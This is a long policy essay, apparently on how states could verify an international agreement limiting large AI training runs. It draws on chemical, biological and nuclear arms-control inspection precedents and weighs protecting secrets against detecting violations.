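The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a challenge inspection protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach.

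The staffing rules also limit leaks of secrets. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the inspection team must be as small as the job allows and may not include nationals of the accusing or inspected state. Governments rehearsed such inspections while negotiating the convention, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested managed access on a host that was really hiding something.

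Covering equipment would work in a data centre if the covered part were small. A host might want to shroud ten racks that contain secret network equipment. If each rack held 32 AI chips instead, the 320 chips would need about 25 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could therefore accept ten shrouded racks, but not 900, which could complete the same run in 100 days. The convention suggests lifting part of a shroud to show that nothing forbidden is underneath. At a data centre, the host could open one server in a covered rack, or let inspectors measure the rack's power supply.

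Switching off screens protects job names and customer details. Inspectors can still count chips with the screens off, but they lose the evidence of what the chips are computing. At a chemical plant, inspectors can look at pipes and test residues while every computer is off. An AI workload leaves hardly any physical trace apart from its power use, so the inspectors' best evidence is on the systems that the host most wants to log off.

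Random selection is more promising. Suppose the site with 100,000 chips has 20 halls of 5,000, and an undeclared run occupies six of them. Inspectors who enter five halls at random have an 87% chance of reaching at least one of the six, though they would still have to recognise the run. Random selection also protects the host's secrets less with each visit. If inspectors make a new random choice of five halls on each of ten visits, they will on average have seen all but about one of the 20. A host with one secret hall would want to exclude it from the draw, but a cheating state would then put its undeclared run there.

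The duty to answer in another way could help with such a hall. The host might show inspectors the incoming power cables and cooling pipes from outside. If these could support no more than 2 megawatts, the hall could hold about 1,400 chips of the assumed kind, which would need more than five years for a forbidden run, so inspectors would not need to go in. This check would not be enough for a hall with a 40-megawatt supply, which could complete the run in about 100 days. Managed access can therefore protect small secret facilities quite well, but for large ones inspectors need some evidence about the computation itself.

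### Checks that reveal only the answer

The chemical convention's rule for samples comes close to what AI inspectors would need. The host may limit the analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the convention and the substances they break down into, and the laboratory then reports only on those. The equivalent for AI is a test run on secret data that reveals only whether the host kept to the agreement.

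*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a simple version. An auditor sends computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. At a busy commercial site, most chips would fail this test for innocent reasons. The test would be much more useful on chips that the host has logged as idle. In the earlier example, the logs showed 80 million idle chip-hours, but the power meter suggested that chips were working for up to 73 million of them. If they were working for all 73 million, about 91% of the puzzles sent to these chips would have gone unanswered, provided that a busy chip could not pause its job and reply in time.

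Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious system for checking the content of the work. It relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but if the host later changes the file, the string no longer matches. The check would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the host's data centre and monitor it for tampering.
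2. As the chips work, the system produces commitments to the code, data and results, and sends these to the inspectors.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the commitments, and the host sends the matching files in encrypted form to a jointly trusted data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, then test whether the work complied with the agreement. The test can include running the work again to see whether it gives the declared result.
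5. Both sides receive the answer, and the computers delete the files.

Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of records. A forbidden run would use 69 million of the 240 million chip-hours available at the example site in 100 days, or 29%. If every chip-hour has a record and re-running a false record always exposes it, checking nine randomly chosen records would give a 95% chance of catching the run. If the host spread the run over a year and three such sites, inspectors would need to check about 112 records in total, or about 38 from each site. Making sure that the records cover all the chips' work is harder, because inspectors can't sample work that was never recorded.

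#### Where the records would come from

One of the two sources of commitments that Harack and colleagues describe is confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already offer. It keeps data encrypted against outsiders while the chip works and lets the chip produce evidence of what code it is running. An agreement could start using this soon, but both governments would have to trust the chip's designer and maker, because inspectors cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

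The other source is new hardware, installed on the network cables, that would only calculate commitments to the data passing through. Because it does not need the most advanced manufacturing, the two sides could make it together in an older factory, or test it closely enough for both to trust it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices of this general kind might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

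Chips working on the same job exchange too much data for such a device to record the traffic on every link. Harack and colleagues suggest placing one at the boundary of each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. With 250 chips in a pod, the example site would need 400 devices. Someone replacing a chip inside a pod could also add a hidden connection, so Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector may have to watch each repair. At about 14 replacements a day, inspectors would probably need to be on site permanently.

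#### The jointly trusted data centre

The checks would take place in a building in a neutral country or under an international body, and both sides would control who and what goes in. The building has to be very secure, because re-running a step of training requires the model's weights at that step. Even one sampled record could therefore contain the secret the host most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

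They think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to the remaining security problems. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be safe from a serious attack by a leading cyber power. A building used to check a small sample of work could be cut off from outside networks, which would help, but it would also be one of the most attractive targets in the world for spies.

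Another limit is that the system can only apply rules that software can test. It also has trouble with AI systems that use the internet as they work, because information can enter and leave through outside tools. A host might smuggle data out in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise. Re-running the work may not give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors would have to allow a margin for innocent differences, which a cheating state could try to exploit.

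Armed forces would also worry about revealing where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some chips in shipping containers, which both sides would inspect and seal before the military moved them to secret locations. The containers would keep sending proof that nobody had tampered with them. An adversary might still locate them by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and using the timing of the sensor readings to work out how far away each container was. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

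#### How ready these methods are

Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They know of no existing system that gives both full secrecy and full proof, though some of the parts exist, including confidential computing, cryptographic commitments and network equipment. As of December 2026, there is no public record of rival governments testing a whole system at a working AI data centre. Until someone runs such a test, five years is an expert estimate that depends on political will as much as engineering.

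### When harmless data stops being harmless

Daley says any such system must meet a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring has to separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected side must also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. In War on the Rocks, he writes that it is conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

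The written finding from the example visit would fail the requirement to deal only with compliance, because a rival could learn a lot else from the figures behind it. The site's chips fail at about 5% a year, which shows how many spares the host needs. They were busy for two-thirds of the available time, which shows how much more work the host could take on in a crisis. A safer report would state only whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden run.

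A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal roughly what the unexplained total is. If the total could be anywhere between zero and 240 million chip-hours, inspectors could narrow it to a range of about two million with seven questions, each asking whether it was above a new figure chosen after the last answer. The two sides would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

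The host can check what inspectors collect if all the data passes through equipment it can monitor, and can check what they disclose if every report uses an agreed form. Checking what they keep is harder, because once data has left the site, nobody can prove that no copy exists. Storing the records at the host's site under two locks, one for each side, would be safer. Inspectors could still remember what they saw, and could pass it to an intelligence service if one had recruited them.

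Daley also warns that better AI analysis will extract more from the same data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival who combined those reports with satellite images, hiring and publications might learn when the next model is due. Governments have to consider what a rival could infer from stored records with future AI systems as well as present ones. Better analysis helps inspectors find a forbidden run, but it can also make the host less willing to let them collect data.

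Harack and colleagues are less worried than Daley about aggregated data. They say that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data a chip is processing, but that totals over longer periods do not pose the same risk. Both positions can be right, because totals hide the data but still show the schedule. Daley does not measure how much a rival would learn. The rival's intelligence agencies may already know some of it, and only new information would make the host worse off.

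Delaying the reports would make them less useful to spies, but also to inspectors, who need evidence every few days to stop a run in progress. A better compromise would be to send short yes-or-no reports that often and keep the detailed records locked up at the site.

### Getting through the door of a private company

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which covers inspections of private chemical plants in the United States, could serve as a model for inspecting private data centres. Officials must first ask the owner or operator for consent, as Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) sets out. If the owner or operator refuses, the officials need a warrant.

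An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725* requires officials to tell the judge how the international inspectorate selected the site. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if they show, among other things, that the convention is in force and covers the site. A random draw from a list of declared data centres would fit this procedure well, because officials could easily show that nobody had singled out the company.

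A challenge inspection without consent needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause: reasonable grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. This could be a serious obstacle to AI inspections. In the earlier example, an automatic alarm had a 7% chance of indicating a real violation, and a judge would probably require stronger evidence. A foreign government that had such evidence might refuse to show it to an American court. An AI agreement would therefore need a national law that made undeclared training runs illegal and set the standard of evidence for a warrant.

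The act also forbids anyone to wilfully refuse entry for an authorised inspection or disrupt it, according to GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. It allows agreements on how to inspect a particular facility to replace the standard procedures. A data-centre operator could use such an agreement to settle in advance which racks inspectors may examine and when they may open servers.

Two other provisions would cause trouble if Congress copied them into a law on AI. The act forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A similar rule for data would prevent the host from sending files to a jointly trusted data centre in a neutral country. The act also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention itself does not contain. Since both governments treat advanced AI as a national security matter, a clause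 like this could exempt every site that mattered, and China would have no reason to accept a narrower exemption for itself.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

Concern about trade secrets has helped defeat an inspection system before. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and from 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing enough to detect cheating.

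*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the problem governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. The problem is severe in biology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have to look closely at legitimate companies to tell the difference. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe it uses. Inspectors who took a swab to look for anthrax could carry that microbe out of the building, much as inspectors who sampled a record of AI training could carry out a model's weights.

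Commercial secrecy was one of several reasons for the failure. Daley also cites disputes over export controls and over research on defences against biological weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers also doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, so they were willing to go without verification. That last reason would not apply to an AI agreement if governments thought a single secret model could change the balance of power. They would then need inspections more, but would also have more to lose if inspectors learned their secrets.

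Large AI clusters are easier to recognise than biological weapons plants, which should help inspectors. Companies' attitudes may matter as much. American chemical manufacturers helped to shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification, while drug companies opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Before settling the text of an AI agreement, governments could hold practice inspections at a few commercial data centres to find out whether AI companies are likely to support inspections or oppose them.

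## Would an international body arouse less suspicion than states?

Even with limits on what inspectors can see, it still matters who they are. A host might show its loading dock to engineers from an international body but not to officials of a rival government. Proposals for AI inspections often leave open whether states or an international body should carry them out. Wasil and colleagues, for example, write of "national or international inspectors" and leave the design of an international verifier to future work.

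The case for an international body runs as follows:

1. A host will suspect a rival's inspectors of spying.
2. International staff have less reason to pass on the host's secrets or to invent breaches.
3. Other governments will believe international findings more readily.
4. Hosts will therefore give international inspectors more access.

### Why a host might trust international staff more

A host has good reason to treat a rival's inspectors as intelligence collectors, even if none of them works for an intelligence agency, because their job is to report what they see to their own government. An American official inspecting a Chinese data centre would be expected to tell Washington what she saw, but an international inspector who told Washington the same things would be breaking the rules of her employment.

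But international inspectors are citizens of some country too, and most will need a job there when their contracts end. Intelligence services can also recruit them. Suppose ten inspectors visit a site, and there is a 2% chance that a particular rival has recruited any given one of them. The chance that the rival has at least one source on the team is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the team included the rival's own officials, the chance would be 100%.

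If five foreign services try to recruit inspectors, making 50 independent attempts in total with a 2% chance of success each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. An international team makes the main rival less likely to learn the host's secrets, but it gives other countries a chance to learn them that they would not have under a two-party arrangement. The United States and China would probably accept that tradeoff, since each worries mostly about the other.

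Fewer leaks could also make an agreement possible where the conflict between transparency and security would otherwise prevent one. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needed at least a 75% chance of noticing a violation, but leaks made any level of access above 70% unacceptable. If international staff leaked little enough to raise that limit to 80%, the two sides could reach a deal.

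International staff also have less to gain from a false accusation than a rival government, which might invent a breach to justify sanctions or to escape its own obligations. But an inspectorate may be tempted to find something to justify its budget, or to find nothing in a country that pays a large share of it. Requiring inspectors from three countries to sign each finding would make it hard to invent a breach, because all three would have to lie. It would do less to stop them from going easy on a powerful member.

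### How the United States used UN inspectors in Iraq

The best-known case of a government spying through an international inspectorate is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to verify Iraq's disarmament. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor.

UNSCOM began installing cameras at Iraqi sites in 1993 and eventually covered more than 300. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), writing in The Washington Post, reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between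 Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such messages travel in narrow beams between hilltops, so aircraft and satellites have trouble picking them up.

The intercepted messages were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, American officials recognised that the interception might discredit international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. They did not tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, though the CIA notified the two men's American deputy.

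Gellman's account rests on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the account because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything that did not belong. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

The US government did confirm a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors used commercial scanners to record the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. According to TIME, UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter had persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners. The operation was meant to find hidden weapons,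 but the same forces guarded Saddam, so the recordings were also useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

These reports appeared between January and March 1999. UNSCOM had already left Iraq the previous December, just before American and British air strikes, but the reports made its return much harder. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility, and Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished.

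A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible. UNMOVIC, the replacement body, adopted this rule. The UN would pay UNMOVIC's staff, who could not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could accept experts lent free of charge by governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. National intelligence services could give UNMOVIC information but could expect none in return.

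UNSCOM's failure is therefore stronger evidence against borrowed staff than against international inspectors in general. But the new employment rules would not have exposed a hidden antenna. An AI inspectorate would need sensors, network taps and cameras, and some of the best suppliers would be American or Chinese. Both countries would have to test every device. They would also have to supervise every repair, because maintenance visits can be a cover for spying. According to Gellman, the relay system's main designer made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996.

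This risk matters because international bodies depend heavily on remote equipment. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors the parties sent themselves.

UNMOVIC did not gain access quickly either, despite its better rules. Iraq refused to admit it until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Until then, Iraq seems to have hoped that sanctions would weaken without any concession from it. Using independent staff removes one reason for a host to refuse inspections, but the host may have others.

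### Whose accusations other governments believe

Governments outside a dispute have to decide whether an accusation is honest. Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has carried out a forbidden training run. It expects an international inspectorate to report a real breach 90% of the time, and to report one by mistake 2% of the time when there is none. If the inspectorate reports a breach, the neutral government's estimate rises to

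(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 83%.

Now suppose the accusation comes from the state's main rival. The neutral government expects the rival to report every real breach, but also to invent one 30% of the time when there is none. Its estimate rises only to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 27%.

A neutral government might join sanctions if it thought there was an 83% chance that a breach had happened, but probably not at 27%. These figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often the government thinks each accuser would report a breach that did not happen. The figure for a rival with a reputation for honesty would be much higher than 27%. A rival's inspectors would also be very convincing if they found nothing wrong, since they would have a strong motive to look for faults.

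A rival state trusts its own inspectors, even if other countries doubt their findings. Those doubts may not matter much if the two states can punish each other's violations without help, but they matter a great deal if the response depends on other countries, for example to stop selling chips to the violator.

Even an international body's findings can look partisan when governments decide what to do with them. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they found, and a board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. A host country can come to distrust both the inspectors and the board, as Iran has in its dispute with the agency.

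### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. This chronology comes from a November 2026 report by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

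Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025, but some inspections continued. In November, Al Wakeel News quoted Grossi as saying the agency had carried out more than ten inspections since the June war, none at the bombed sites of Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In September, Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

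A second war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, stopped all inspections on the ground. Since then, inspectors are known to have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went there in June and September and were working there again in late October, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA does not know where this material is now. Grossi's November report stated that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That statement concerns what inspectors could not check and is not an accusation that Iran is building a weapon.

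Iranian officials and media have accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of serving Iran's enemies. In June 2026, the Iranian news agency Mehr accused the IAEA, without giving evidence, of biased reporting and of leaking confidential information to Israel. On 15 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi suggested that the IAEA probably wanted access to the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune reported in *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

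Gharibabadi's suspicion could be reasonable even if every inspector were honest. If inspectors reported that enriched uranium had survived in a particular tunnel, the countries that bombed Iran would learn where to strike next. A data centre could face the same problem after an air strike or sabotage, because a routine chip count would show the attacker how much of the site still worked. Choosing inspectors from neutral countries would not help, since their reports go to member governments. An AI agreement should therefore set out in advance what inspectors may report about a site after an attack.

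The board's membership adds to the distrust. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Mejor Informado's *Grossi reclamó a Irán acceso a sus plantas nucleares*. The board made the referral in September 2026, the first of its kind in 20 years. The United States had bombed Iran before it helped write the resolution. If China were accused of an undeclared training run, it would likewise care more about which governments voted on the inspectors' report than about the inspectors' nationalities.

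However, Iran may be refusing access mainly for reasons other than suspicion. In September, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until political talks made progress. In November, Gharibabadi demanded a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's other conditions. Iran may be withholding access to win concessions or to hide something. Grossi insisted that war does not cancel Iran's legal duties. He also rejected security as a reason for keeping inspectors out, because his teams work near the front line in Ukraine.

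Iran's willingness to admit IAEA inspectors to Bushehr suggests that it doesn't believe they are all spies, since a government that believed this would presumably keep them out of every site. But the evidence is inconclusive, because Bushehr is a power plant running on Russian fuel. It probably holds few military secrets, so Iran risks little by letting inspectors in.

The case still partly supports the claim that international inspectors get more access. The agency made more than ten inspections in the months after the United States bombed Iran, and Iran seems very unlikely to have admitted American officials at all. Most countries also cooperate. Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and visited over 1,400 facilities and other places, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk.

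But the agency lost access to the most important sites when it most needed to inspect them. The same could happen to an AI inspectorate in a crisis between the United States and China, so negotiators should not count on its international status to preserve its access.

### Using national intelligence while protecting its sources

In *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), Acton says that national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates have complementary strengths. National agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international bodies can follow up on the ground because governments see them as legitimate. Acton considers intelligence sharing risky for both sides but critical to effective verification, and notes that it became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

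As with challenge inspections, governments often keep evidence of cheating to themselves to protect their sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe how the United States had clear signs in 1978 that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials kept quiet, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries act. President Kennedy published intelligence about Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That won him support, but the CIA's director concluded the following year that such disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

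A government may know of a hidden data centre but stay silent because publishing the evidence would lose it a source there that it values more than exposing the site. Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body should receive such evidence, analyse it and act on it without passing it on to all its members.

Now suppose the government can show the evidence to three analysts at the inspectorate, each with a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is about 6%, so the expected loss is 0.9. Even if the evidence is worth only 7 because the inspectorate cannot show it to the world, the government gains about 6 by sharing it. If 50 people could read the file, the chance of a leak would be 64% and the expected loss 9.5, so the government would again withhold the evidence.

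Some evidence suggests that governments respond this way. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, analysed intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection for intelligence at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency also gained wider inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, which could explain part of the fall in suspected facilities.

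Relying on tips from states gives well-informed states subtle influence over what the inspectorate finds. Suppose American intelligence finds two undeclared data centres in China and one in an allied country, and Washington reports only the two in China. Even if every tip is true and the inspectors handle each one fairly, the inspectorate will find violations only in China. China cannot examine the secret evidence and may conclude that the inspectorate works for Washington.

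An inspectorate could limit this problem by using intelligence only to decide where to look, and basing its findings only on what inspectors saw and measured. A false tip would then subject an innocent host to an unnecessary visit, but would not lead to a false verdict. The inspectorate could also publish how many inspections began with a tip and how many of those found a breach, so that members could judge how reliable the tips were. Selective reporting would remain a problem, and the best remedy is to have several rival governments supply tips about each other.

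Governments that send their own inspectors do not need to share their intelligence with anyone. They can choose a site based on a secret source and ask to visit it, although the host may still guess the source.

### The number of inspection relationships

If every member of an agreement may inspect every other, n states create n(n − 1) one-way relationships. One international inspectorate needs only n.

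| Members | Relationships if states inspect each other | Relationships with one inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 380 | 20 |

With 20 members, each host would have to deal with 19 foreign inspectorates. If all 19 visited its largest data centre once a year, inspectors would arrive about every three weeks. If each team opened 300 servers, as in the earlier example, the operator would have to open 5,700 a year. A single inspectorate could make four visits, open 1,200 servers and give the results to every member.

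In practice, states would not need all 380 relationships. If only five of the 20 had large data centres, 95 relationships would cover them (5 × 19), and if only the United States and China did, 38 would be enough. Smaller members could also accept an ally's findings or send a joint team. But a joint team needs a common budget, procedures and way of reporting, which makes it much like an international inspectorate.

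The argument does not depend on whether anyone trusts international staff more, but it does not favour an international body when there are only two members. The United States and China would need two inspection relationships with or without one. If they created a new organisation, they would also have to negotiate its rules, budget and leadership.

### What past treaties did

The treaty record fits this pattern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and inspectors from an organisation, either an existing one or one the treaty created, in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used inspectors from such organisations in 47.4% of cases.

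This association does not establish cause, and it came out of a two-day research sprint. The percentages may also rest on few cases. For example, two cases in 41 would give a rate of 4.9%, and reclassifying two more would cut the tenfold difference to about fivefold. The cases are not independent either, because one treaty can contain several mechanisms and negotiators copy from earlier treaties.

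Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern: a neutral secretariat avoids having to coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The figures fit the coordination explanation better. If suspicion were the main reason for choosing international inspectors, the most hostile pairs of states should have used them most. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, which had more reason than almost anyone to fear each other's spies, inspected each other directly. Pairs of states that distrusted each other even more may have signed no treaty at all, and would then be missing from the data.

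On this evidence, an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably use state-run inspection, while one with 20 members would have a stronger case for an international body. Even among treaties with many members, slightly more than half of the cases did not involve institutional inspectors, so negotiators would have precedent for choosing another arrangement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for AI because they expect an effective agreement to need many members.

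### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The strongest example of state-run inspection comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. The arrangement continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, with Russia taking over the Soviet side.

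Reciprocity helped restrain both Washington and Moscow. If the Americans at Votkinsk had been caught collecting secrets unrelated to the treaty, Moscow could have restricted them and told its own inspectors in Utah to collect secrets too. Iraq could not retaliate against Washington in this way in the 1990s, because it had no inspectors in the United States. It could punish only the UN commission, whose leaders did not know about the hidden antennas.

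State-run inspection also lets a government choose the people it considers best qualified. It could send engineers with security clearances who already know how leading AI laboratories train models. They would be more likely than generalists to notice that a log did not match the hardware. They would also learn more from anything they saw by accident, so a host would have more reason to fear them.

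Another advantage is that each government can trust what its own inspectors report, and can act on it without waiting for an international council to vote. Baker counts the INF system among those with no known major failure. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. The United States and China could similarly start with commercial data centres used mostly to answer customers' requests, before opening the sites where companies train their most advanced models.

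The Votkinsk example is less helpful for checking workloads, because inspectors at a gate could watch for chips but could not detect a forbidden training run. A rival's officials would need evidence from inside the building to do that, and the fear of spying is greatest there. One side would also have to send 1,500 resident inspectors if each of 50 data centres needed 30, as Votkinsk did.

Reciprocity also works best when both sides have similar secrets to protect. If American developers were a year ahead, Chinese inspectors could learn more in the United States than American inspectors could learn in China, so an American threat to retaliate in kind would restrain China less. The leading country might then prefer international staff, even in an agreement with only two members.

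## Setting up an inspectorate: staff, votes and mixed models

Negotiators have options beyond inspection by a rival's officials or by a global agency alone. Two countries can share an agency, as Brazil and Argentina do for nuclear material, or a regional body can work alongside a global one, as in Europe. Proposals for AI add a joint secretariat that mainly checks records, and a third country that does some of the verifying. In practice, these models differ in who appoints inspectors, who can reject them, who orders a visit, who sees the raw data, who pays, and who can change the procedures.

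### Who decides what

Hosts usually have the right to reject individual inspectors. This protects them from suspected spies, but it also lets them remove the inspectors most likely to detect a violation. In September 2023 Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, who by Grossi's account made up about a third of the agency's most experienced team there. Suppose an AI inspectorate has 200 inspectors, of whom 40 know in detail how developers train large models. A host allowed to reject 20% of the inspectors could remove all 40. If the limit applied within each speciality, at least 32 of them would remain.

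Routine visits should not need anyone's decision. If a random draw sets the dates, a government can stop a visit only by openly breaking the agreement. Challenge inspections do need a decision, and the safest voting rule is the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

National teams would take everything they recorded home to their governments. An agency can keep the recordings and give governments only its findings, as the IAEA does with most of its inspection data. At the most sensitive sites, the agency could leave the data there and send staff to read it.

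The procedures will need frequent changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules have stayed largely the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even the convention's fast track for technical changes can take about a year: 90 days for the council to make a recommendation, 90 for any party to object, and 180 before the change takes effect. New START was more flexible, because its joint commission normally met twice a year and could adjust inspection procedures without a new ratification. An AI agreement could let engineers from both sides revise the inspection manual every six months, and require the governments' approval only for changes that let inspectors see more.

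### An agency shared by two rivals

Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Neither country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, and both had uranium enrichment plants that no international inspector visited. ABACC sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Most of these inspectors have jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and work for ABACC when it calls on them. Each government names two of the four members of the agency's supervisory commission, and the two countries split the cost.

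In an AI version, American inspectors would still enter Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors would enter American ones. But they would share the same manual, training and confidentiality rules, and both governments would receive each report at the same time. That would prevent many arguments about what inspectors saw. An inspector could still tell her own government more than she wrote in the report, so the risk of spying would be only a little lower than with ordinary national teams.

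A commission with two members from each side also cannot find against either country unless one of that country's own appointees agrees. At ABACC, the IAEA makes up for this by inspecting the same plants and drawing its own conclusions, but an AI agency would have no outside body to do the same. Argentina and Brazil, ABACC's two member countries, were also easier to reconcile than the United States and China would be, because neither South American country had nuclear weapons and their relations had been improving for years.

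Sharing an agency did not settle every dispute over secrets either. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying they contained trade secrets. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while the machines themselves stayed hidden. A similar compromise might work for server racks if inspectors could check the power supply and network cables.

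### A regional body that works with a global one

Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, has stronger powers over companies than any other inspectorate described here. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. If a company turns them away, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce the inspection, and the president must decide within three days. An American judge who demanded probable cause for a challenge inspection could delay inspectors for much longer. The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules, for example by placing it under outside management for up to four months or, as the heaviest penalty, by taking away some or all of its nuclear material.

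These powers depend on a court that all the members accept, and no court has such authority over both the United States and China. Euratom is therefore a better model for the smaller members of a large agreement. If eight of the 20 states in the example agreement belonged to the EU and shared one regional inspectorate, a global body would deal with 13 inspection systems instead of 20.

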